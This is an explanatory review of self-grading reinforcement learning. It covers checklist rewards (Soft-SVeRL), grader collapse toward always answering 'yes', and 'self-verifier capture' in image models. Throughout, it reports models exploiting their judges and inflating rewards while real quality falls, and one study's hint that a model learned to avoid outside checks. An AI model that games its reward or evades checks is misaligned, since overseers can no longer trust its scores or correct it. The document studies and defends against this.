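A majority vote only works as a reward when answers are short enough to compare. It doesn't work for many everyday requests, such as a request for a reading list, which a model can satisfy in many ways or only in part. In May 2026 the AI company Cohere published *Soft-SVeRL*, a method that splits each request into a checklist. The model writes a response and grades it one item at a time, and the share of items that pass sets its reward.

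### How a checklist becomes a reward

DeepSeek-R1 turns each prompt into a fixed list of yes/no questions, usually five to eight, before training begins. In an example from Cohere's web page on *Soft-SVeRL*, a user asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and "Happy reading!" at the end. This prompt produces five questions. A complete response earns 1.0, one that leaves out the authors earns 0.8, and one that only expresses a preference for science fiction earns 0.

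The next table shows how these rewards change as the grader becomes more lenient. The numbers in parentheses are the advantages if the three responses form a group.

| Response | Accurate grader | Grader accepts missing authors | Grader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 (+0.40) | 1.0 (+0.33) | 1.0 (0) |
| No authors | 0.8 (+0.20) | 1.0 (+0.33) | 1.0 (0) |
| Off topic | 0 (−0.60) | 0 (−0.67) | 1.0 (0) |

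Even with an accurate grader, the response without authors has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Partial credit always carries this risk. Soft-SVeRL can reduce it by multiplying the score of every incomplete response by a factor β. If β is 0.5, the response without authors scores 0.4 and its advantage falls to −0.07.

A checklist is meant to make grading less noisy by averaging several judgements. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*) for *K* items. Cohere tested this with a separate grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It accepted only 48% of correct responses when judging them whole, but recognised 87% of the requirements that responses met when judging each requirement separately.

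Cohere trained a small model, Command R7B, on about 56,000 prompts and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the model scored 84.2% when trained with checklist rewards and 80.8% when trained with verdicts on whole responses. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, whole-response verdicts did slightly better (85.6% against 85.0%), so a checklist seems to help most when the grader is weak.

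### Why the grader becomes lenient

A grader does not have to be strict to be useful. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted 28% of unmet requirements, yet training with it raised the IFEval score by 10 points. What matters is the difference between how often the grader accepts met and unmet items. If these rates are *m* and *f*, a response's average score is

*f* + (*m* − *f*) × share of items it meets.

With GPT-OSS-20B's rates of 87% and 28%, a response that meets 80% of its items scores about 0.75, and meeting the rest would add 0.12. If the grader becomes more lenient and the rates rise to 97% and 80%, the same response scores 0.94, but meeting the rest would add only 0.03. In always-yes collapse, both rates approach 100%, so meeting more items adds almost nothing to the score.

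*Soft-SVeRL* gives two causes for this collapse. One is that the grader shares the generator's blind spots. A model may be most overconfident about the responses it writes most easily. Testing the grader on other models' responses might not reveal this, because in training it grades only what the current policy writes.

The other cause is that both roles share the same weights. As with V1's objective, the full gradient has two parts. One makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the other raises the scores of responses the model already writes. The second part is zero with a separate grader, because training doesn't change that grader's weights, but with a shared grader the reward can rise just because the grader becomes more lenient.

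If the reward reinforces only the response, the second part disappears, and leniency can grow only as a side effect of the shared weights. Cohere says that the generator and verifier in its unprotected run were "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which suggests that the reward reinforced the verdicts too.

In that run, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward rose. A comparison with another of Cohere's runs hints at which cause did more damage. When a frozen copy of the initial model graded the responses, the score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost exactly where it started. The frozen copy had the same blind spots as the generator at the start of training but could not become more lenient. It taught the model nothing, but it did no harm. The runs had different lengths, so this is only suggestive. (The next section describes a direct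 comparison of frozen and shared graders, for image generators.)

Freezing a poor grader does not improve it, either. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model that penalised its own rule violations failed to improve, whether the critic was a live or a frozen copy of the model. Li and Shi blame the critic's false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations it reported.

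Collapse alone does not explain why the model got worse, because learning stops once every response gets full marks. The damage must have come earlier, or from training on the verdicts. One possible cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage, as with GRPO-Verif's penalty for invalid outputs. When the grader approves almost everything, a single stray "no" can move the model as much as a complete failure. Cohere also used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the model close to its starting point.

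### The repairs, step by step

Soft-SVeRL adds four safeguards. A training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt.
2. It judges each item of each response several times. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". A response that passes every item earns 1, and any other earns β times the share it passes.
3. The trainer stores confident verdicts for later practice. It labels an item "yes" if at least 75% of the votes were "yes", and "no" if at most 37.5% were. It stores nothing in between.
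4. The trainer draws an item from this store or from a fixed set of examples with known labels. The model judges the item again, and a verdict that matches the label earns 1.
5. The trainer selects responses that failed at least one item and penalises the model's yes-votes on them.
6. One update combines the three objectives: J = J_gen + λ_v · J_ver − λ_p · J_part.

J_gen is the reward for responses, J_ver is the reward for matching labels, and J_part is the rate of yes-votes on failed responses. The two λs are weights.

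Repeated voting makes the reward less random, but the number of votes also changes how strict the test is. To reach 75%, an item needs all three votes when there are three, but only six when there are eight. The table shows how often an item passes if the votes are independent.

| Chance of "yes" on each vote | One vote | Three votes | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 14% |
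| 70% | 70% | 34% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 96% |

If a response meets all six items on its list and the model recognises each one 90% of the time, the response passes the whole list only 15% of the time with three votes per item, compared with 79% with eight. Eight votes therefore credit good responses much more reliably. But the last row also applies to an unmet item that the model nearly always accepts, and in that case more votes make the error more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for majority votes on questions with two possible answers. Extra votes remove random variation, but if the model leans towards the wrong answer, they make a wrong majority almost inevitable.

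The labelled examples are the external anchor. Each consists of a prompt, a response, an item and a known label, so a grader that always answers "yes" loses reward on every example labelled "no". Their weakness is that the set is fixed, while the generator's mistakes change during training.

Replay, the practice on stored verdicts, addresses this by using the model's recent responses. Its labels come only from the model's own votes, but the thresholds favour rejection. If the model is equally likely to vote "yes" or "no" on an item, eight votes produce a "yes" label 14% of the time and a "no" label 36% of the time. This should counteract leniency, though it also teaches the model to reject some items that the response met.

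### Why the penalty covers only failed responses

Cohere motivates the penalty on yes-votes with a formula for the ideal generator. Suppose that training maximises the reward *R* while a KL penalty with weight κ keeps the generator near a reference model. The best generator then writes a response *y* with log-probability

log π_ref(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/κ − log *Z*.

Here π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the reference model writes *y*. The term *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it grows when all rewards rise. A good response therefore becomes more likely only if its reward rises relative to the others.

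For example, if a good and a flawed response are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, with κ at 0.2, the ideal generator writes the good one 88% of the time. If a more lenient grader adds 0.2 to both rewards, that share stays at 88%. If the grader instead lowers the flawed response's reward to 0.2, the share rises to 95%.

So to make good responses more likely, the grader should raise their scores and lower the scores of what the generator typically writes. The penalty roughly does the lowering, but applying it to everything the generator writes would also lower the scores of responses that met every requirement. Cohere therefore applies it only to responses that failed at least one item, and only on items that got at least one yes-vote, because those votes are the most likely to be too generous.

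The selection is still crude, because a response can fail one item and meet the rest. Suppose the model votes eight times on each of the five items for the book list without authors. Two votes on the authors item are wrongly "yes", and all 32 votes on the other four items are correctly "yes". The rule selects all 34 yes-votes, though only two are wrong. Cohere describes the targets as items with mixed votes, and unanimous items would be excluded if the trainer compared each vote only with the others on the same item. If it doesn't, the penalty discourages the same correct verdicts that the replay practice rewards.

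The penalty also depends on the grader still rejecting something, so it disappears once every response passes every item. It can slow the grader's drift towards always saying "yes", but cannot reverse the collapse once it is complete. The labelled examples can reverse it, as long as the model still says "no" often enough for training to reinforce that answer.

This penalty is the only one of the four repairs that is a form of quality coupling, since it makes the training of the verdicts depend on whether the response succeeded. The reward for matching a label is the same for good and bad responses. The replay filter depends on how sure the model is, and it keeps clear failures as well as clear successes. The coupling guards against blanket approval, which is a different purpose from that of V1's pairing rule. A model has little to gain from failing on purpose under Soft-SVeRL, because it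 loses its reward for the response and practises grading in a separate prompt. The coupling's weakness is that the model's own votes decide which responses count as failures.

### What each repair added

Cohere compared four protected runs, each 100 steps long. The untrained model scored 73.89%.

| Labelled examples | Replay | Votes per item | Penalty weight | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3 | 0.5 | 74.77% |
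| Yes | No | 3 | 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.1 | 76.27% |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 0.1 | 77.02% |

A lighter penalty helped, which fits the concern that the penalty suppresses correct approvals. Replay and extra votes then raised the score further, though the gain from extra votes may come as much from the easier passing threshold as from reduced noise.

Each change added less than one percentage point, or about four prompts out of 541. A single score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.8 points, although comparing runs on the same prompts is somewhat more precise. Cohere also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which tends to favour lucky results. The total gain of 3.1 points is more convincing than the ranking of the repairs.

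Every run used the labelled examples and a nonzero penalty, so the experiments show that a light penalty did better than a heavy one, but not that a penalty was needed.

### Comparison with outside verifiers

The runs with other sources of reward lasted longer, so the table gives the number of steps.

| Source of reward | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts, unprotected | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen initial model | 200 | 73.83% |
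| Own verdicts, best protected run | 100 | 77.02% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| Rule-based checks | 500 | 88.92% |

Self-verification achieved less than a third of the gain from GPT-OSS-20B, but its gain was measured at step 100 and GPT-OSS-20B's at step 200. The GPT-OSS-20B run had gained 8.5 points by step 200, so at a steady pace it would have gained about 4.3 by step 100. The true figure was probably higher, since training often improves a model fastest at the beginning. The protected model may have learned more slowly, but the difference at step 100 is likely much smaller than the table suggests.

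It is less clear what would have happened to the protected model after that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes a run with majority-vote rewards whose accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A run of 100 steps could end before such a decline becomes visible.

A policy can also learn to exploit a separate grader whose weights never change, although a strong grader reduces the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with checklist rewards from such a grader. At regular intervals, they took the checklist items that the grader had just begun to accept and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak GPT-4o-mini as grader, this share rose from 39% to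 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to accept an item with two requirements when the response met only one.

### How much came from the labels

The best protected run gained 3.1 points, but some of that gain may have come from training on labelled verdicts rather than from the model's grades of its own responses. Such training can improve a model's responses through the shared weights, as it did in Chen and colleagues' judging-only runs, so Cohere's model might have followed instructions better even without any reward for its responses.

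Two more runs would help separate these effects. One would train the model only on the labelled examples. The other would train a copy of the model on those examples, then freeze it and use it as the grader. If the second did as well as Soft-SVeRL, sharing the weights would save memory but would not improve what the model learns. Without such runs, the experiments show only that self-verification can work alongside labelled examples for 100 steps.

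DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, so the model had outside help beyond the labels. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, when Cohere used checklists from the initial model instead, the score after 200 steps fell from 82.4% to 75.1%. Checklists made from the prompts' true requirements raised it to 85.9%. A self-verifying model that also had to write its own checklists would probably do worse than the one Cohere tested.

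Self-verification doesn't necessarily save compute either. It removes the need to run a second model, but the best version used eight votes per checklist item, whereas the outside verifiers used one. For eight responses and a six-item checklist, that is 384 verdicts per prompt instead of 48.

### Whether replay can reinforce errors

Replay could reinforce the grading errors that cause the problem. If the model accepts an unmet item 90% of the time, then with eight votes the item enters the store labelled "yes" 96% of the time and almost never labelled "no". The model then earns reward for repeating its mistake. Filtering by confidence removes items the model is unsure about but keeps these confident errors.

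*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this danger in training on majority answers. The accuracy of the majority labels kept falling before the model's performance collapsed. Excluding the wrong labels made training stable, which suggests that they were the main cause of the collapse. True labels for a selected 20% of the problems could substantially improve the results, but true labels for randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse.

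In Cohere's runs, replay raised the score by 0.7 points, so any errors it reinforced did not outweigh its benefits within 100 steps. The labelled examples may have corrected some of those errors, but only where the fixed set contained similar mistakes. A more direct test would use checklists made of requirements that a program can check, which Cohere's training prompts already include. The researchers could then count the wrong "yes" labels in storage as training proceeds and see whether the number grows.

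### A self-grading model that did not collapse

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring criteria written for each conversation. As it trained, the model graded its own responses against these criteria, without a KL penalty or any of Soft-SVeRL's repairs. After more than 1,200 steps, its grades still agreed with physicians' judgements at least as well as at the start. On the hardest questions, graded by GPT-4.1, the model scored 0.500, compared with 0.446 for a model trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as its grader.

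So a shared grader does not always become lenient. Qwen3-32B is much larger than Command R7B and was probably a better grader from the start. The training rule may also matter, because Ye and colleagues' update reinforces only the responses and omits the part of the gradient that directly rewards leniency. Since the two studies also used different tasks and criteria, their results do not show which difference prevented the collapse.

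Whether labelled verdicts help also seems to depend on the model. When Ye and colleagues added 1,000 examples graded by GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.354 to 0.380, but the larger Qwen3-32B's score fell. They suspect that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra task interfered with learning to write better responses.

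## Image generators that score their own pictures

In Cohere's runs, a grader seemed to do more harm when it shared weights with the generator than when it was frozen, but the runs were too different to settle the matter. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) reports a controlled comparison using a model that draws pictures and grades whether they match the prompt. It identifies two causes of failure, and freezing the grader removes only one.

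### A model that draws and judges

A *unified visual generator* can draw pictures from text prompts and answer questions about pictures. Scale-RAE, the main model in the study, combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter image generator. The language model reads the prompt and guides the image generator, which turns random noise into a *latent* over 50 steps. The latent is a compressed set of numbers representing the picture, which a decoder can convert into pixels.

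To grade a picture, the trainer feeds its latent back into the language model and asks whether the picture matches the prompt. The reward is the raw score that the model gives to the answer "Yes", so the model is grading its own work. This saves time because the trainer doesn't have to decode the picture or run a second model. A training step takes about 2.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 when outside scorers grade every picture.

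The reward reinforces only the picture. Chen and Pan block the part of the gradient that would raise the reward directly by making the judge more generous. But the language model has two jobs, so when training adjusts how it guides the image generator, its judgement can change too. That leaves two ways for the reward to go wrong:

- *Exploiting*: the model finds pictures that a fixed judge overrates.
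- *Rewriting*: training changes the judge through the shared weights.

The model's own score rises while independent measures of quality fall, a result they call *self-verifier capture*. The causes resemble the two that *Soft-SVeRL* names for text models: shared blind spots and shared weights.

### Separating the two causes

The experiment tests two kinds of judge, each with either the original weights, which stay frozen, or the shared weights that training is changing. The semantic judge is the "Yes" score. The denoising judge adds noise to a finished latent and measures how well the image generator can remove it, so it rewards pictures that the model restores confidently. Training updates the same parts of the model in all four conditions, and the two versions of each judge differ only in the weights they use.

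Chen and Pan ran each condition with five random seeds. Each run had 2,000 steps, with 12 pictures for one prompt at each step, and used no KL penalty. They measured quality with a panel of three outside scorers that predict human preferences (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). They also used GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for. The original model scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval.

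| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval | Variety of pictures (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 points | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 points | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 points | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 points | 0.56 |

A frozen judge cannot change, so the 7.6-point loss comes from exploiting alone. Sharing the weights added only 1.8 points to the loss, which on its own is weak evidence of rewriting. Two other measurements are stronger evidence.

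One measure is the gap between the model's own score and the panel's. For each run, Chen and Pan subtracted the change in the panel's score from the rise in the model's own score, with both in standard deviations of the original model's results. The gap was between 1.93 and 2.99 in the five frozen runs and between 4.85 and 6.51 in the five shared runs. If sharing made no difference, the chance of the shared runs having the five largest gaps would be 1 in 252.

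The other is a fixed test of the judge. It uses 300 prompts prepared before training, each with one latent that matches it and one that doesn't. The judge's *AUC* is the probability that it gives the matching latent the higher score, so guessing would produce 0.5. The frozen judge can't change, so it stayed at 0.812. The shared judge got worse in every run and fell to a median of 0.630, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. It did worst, at 0.585, when the non-matching latent almost matched the prompt.

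The shared judge lost some of its ability to rank pictures, which is not quite the same as always-yes collapse. A judge that raised every picture's score by the same amount would keep its AUC and leave GRPO's updates unchanged.

The model's own score rose further when the weights were shared, even though no update was meant to make the judge worse. One plausible reason is that a judge that ranks badly has more errors to exploit. If so, the two causes reinforce each other, and the 1.8 points do not measure the effect of rewriting alone.

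### Why the damage is hard to see

The pictures from the semantic runs still looked normal. They were nearly as varied as before, and the original model assigned them probabilities within its usual range. The errors were mismatches with the prompts. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead. In another, a white truck became a van.

The denoising runs had the opposite result. The pictures lost about 40% of their variety, but the GenEval score hardly changed. A developer who monitored training for repetitive pictures would have flagged the denoising judge and missed the damage from the semantic one.

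Human raters noticed the mismatch. Three non-experts in image generation compared pairs of pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each picture. Excluding ties, they thought the original model's picture matched the prompt better in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74% with the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference about visual quality. When they found the trained model's picture less faithful, they most often cited an action, a pose or a spatial relation, and cited the type of object only 11% to 14% of the time.

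### A frozen judge goes stale

Even a judge that never changes can become less useful as the model it judges changes. Chen and Pan call this *staleness*. They measured how similarly the frozen judge and the outside panel ranked the current model's pictures. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training.

Some of this drop in correlation may come from selection. Training favours pictures that the judge scores highly, which could narrow the range of scores and lower the correlation even if the judge's errors had not grown. But the loss on GenEval confirms that following the judge's scores did harm.

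In a longer experiment with five rounds of 2,000 steps, Chen and Pan updated the judge between rounds, using current pictures that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Each update helped only briefly. Agreement with the panel peaked at 0.50 after the first update and at 0.19 after the fourth. The judge's labels contained its existing mistakes, which is also the weakness of practising on stored verdicts in *Soft-SVeRL*.

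*VeriFine* (2026), a method for training models to reason about physical tasks, keeps its judge fixed within each round and refines it between rounds using newly exposed grading errors. The correlation between its teacher judge and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

A frozen judge can stay accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, then froze it while it graded a small Qwen3 model in training. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the model's true accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.074, and its average reward never exceeded that accuracy. Chen and Pan's standard runs each produced a similar number of pictures (24,000), so the amount of training does not explain the difference. The calibrated judge may have had fewer errors to exploit, or the Qwen3 model may have changed less.

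### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair stops training from changing the judge and uses a few outside scores to correct its remaining errors. It works like this:

1. **Warm up.** For the first 250 steps, the judge uses the shared weights.
2. **Lock the judge.** The trainer saves a copy of the judge, which supplies the reward from then on. The rest of the model keeps learning.
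3. **Score several noisy versions.** The locked judge scores each latent as it is and with three levels of added noise, and the trainer adds up the scores. A picture must still match the prompt when noise obscures some of it.
4. **Look for disagreement.** The trainer also scores each finished latent with the current, unlocked judge. When this judge has drifted unusually far from the locked one, the trainer picks the three pictures out of 12 whose scores have risen most relative to the locked judge.
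5. **Get outside scores.** The trainer decodes those three pictures and replaces their rewards with the panel's scores, converted to the same scale. It uses the differences to estimate a correction for the other nine.

The threshold for step 4 depends on the budget. To score 1 picture in 16, the trainer calls the panel on about a quarter of the steps. The panel scores about 1,300 pictures over a whole run.

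The repair does not use quality coupling, since no reward trains the judge to give accurate verdicts. Locking the judge only preserves the accuracy it already has, and the outside scores serve as an anchor.

Chen and Pan tested locking on its own in a separate experiment without outside scores. In the next table, the effect of sharing is the increase in the gap between the model's own score and the panel's, compared with using a frozen judge.

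| Judge's weights | Effect of sharing | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared throughout | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Running average of the shared weights | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Locked after the warm-up | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking removed 89% of the effect of sharing. But the panel score still fell by more than three times the 0.17 the researchers would tolerate, because the model could exploit the locked judge. Chen and Pan include the warm-up because a judge frozen from the start goes stale quickly. But the warm-up seems to matter little, since the panel score fell almost as far with a locked judge as with a frozen one.

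The outside scores made a much bigger difference. The next table gives GenEval scores, from 0 to 1, for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a different kind of latent.

| Source of reward | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.495 | 0.730 |
| Locked judge only | 0.449 | 0.694 |
| Locked judge, panel scores 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 0.755 |
| Same, plus scores of noisy versions | 0.585 | 0.780 |
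| Same, plus targeting and correction (full method) | 0.602 | 0.792 |
| Panel scores every picture | 0.515 | 0.743 |
| Separate vision-language model scores every picture | 0.560 | 0.768 |

For Scale-RAE, adding outside scores on a regular schedule raised the result by 9.5 points over a locked judge alone. Scoring noisy versions added another 4.1 points, and choosing pictures by disagreement and correcting the rest added 1.7 more. The study did not test scoring noisy versions without any outside scores, but this is unlikely to be enough, because the model reached only 0.501 with noisy versions when the panel scored 1 picture in 64 on a regular schedule.

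Training did worse when the panel scored every picture. The panel is a set of frozen judges, and a model can learn to raise its scores without following prompts more closely. When the panel was the only source of reward, the panel score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the full method, but GenEval improved less. A few scores from the outside panel corrected the locked judge without becoming the main target of training.

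The vision-language model was a stronger competitor because it judged how well each picture matched the prompt, which is also what GenEval measures. The full method still scored 4.2 points higher on Scale-RAE and took less than a third of the time per step. Excluding ties, the human raters said its pictures matched the prompt better in 61% of comparisons.

The repair also worked on Show-o2, and a locked judge without outside scores failed there too. Chen and Pan did not repeat the four-way comparison on this model, so the evidence for rewriting comes only from Scale-RAE.

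### Could a KL penalty do the same job?

A KL penalty would need no outside scores. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) uses one to limit drift when training unified image models on rewards the models derive themselves. Chen and Pan tried six penalty strengths, and no run met both of their conditions. The weaker penalties let the panel score fall too far, and the stronger ones kept the model's own score from rising by 1.9, the gain Chen and Pan required as a sign of learning.

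This makes sense if the overrated pictures are within the original model's normal range, since a penalty for leaving that range would not single them out. But the test put the penalty at a disadvantage because all the runs used a shared judge, which could be rewritten as well as exploited. The test also required a rise in the model's own score, which capture inflates. A fairer comparison would combine the penalty with a locked judge and measure GenEval.

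### How far this applies to language models

Chen and Pan expect that locking and outside scores would also work for models that write one token at a time, because both need only a score for each output. The noisy versions would need a substitute, such as scoring partial responses. Chen and Pan did not test any of this. No published experiment seems to repeat their four-way comparison with a language model judging its own text, and the available evidence covers the causes separately.

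Text models clearly do exploit their judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using separate frozen models as judges that saw each solution but not the answer key. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not change.

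The errors the judge accepted could be as hard to spot as the mistakes in the pictures. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The evidence for rewriting is weaker. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models only on solving, one became a worse judge and another became a better one. Those models learned from true answers, however, and self-graded rewards might do more damage. In the medical experiment by Ye and colleagues, a shared grader led to better results than a frozen copy. Rewriting could therefore help when training improves the skills needed for judging.

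In one direct comparison using a language model, grading with changing weights even worked better than grading with frozen ones. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a model's confidence in its own tokens as the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model measured this confidence, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. When the current model measured its own confidence, training remained stable.

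That stability may not last, since *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs with the same kind of reward in which the current model's confidence kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics fell to zero. Confidence is also closer to the denoising judge than to the semantic one, because measuring it does not involve asking whether the answer is right. Sharing the weights made no clear difference for the image model with a denoising judge.

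Some text-training methods, such as *Grad2Reward* (2026), already use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Freezing the judge prevents training from changing it, but the model being trained can still exploit the judge's flaws, and the judge can still become outdated. These methods would therefore still benefit from occasional outside checks, and an experiment with text rewards suggests how to distribute those checks.

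In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a frozen reward model and checked some of its responses with two stronger ones. A checked response received the stronger models' score, minus a penalty if the original score had been much too high. The researchers made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the penalty multiplied by the check rate stayed the same. With checks on 20% of responses, outside judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time. With checks on 2% and a penalty ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without checks.

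Wang and colleagues also tried checking responses on which two reward models disagreed, much as Chen and Pan choose pictures. Per check, this worked about as well as choosing at random, whereas for the image model it added 1.3 GenEval points. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check. The model may have been learning to avoid checks, but the excess could also be due to chance. Checks might be harder to avoid under Chen and Pan's method, because its threshold moves with recent disagreement.
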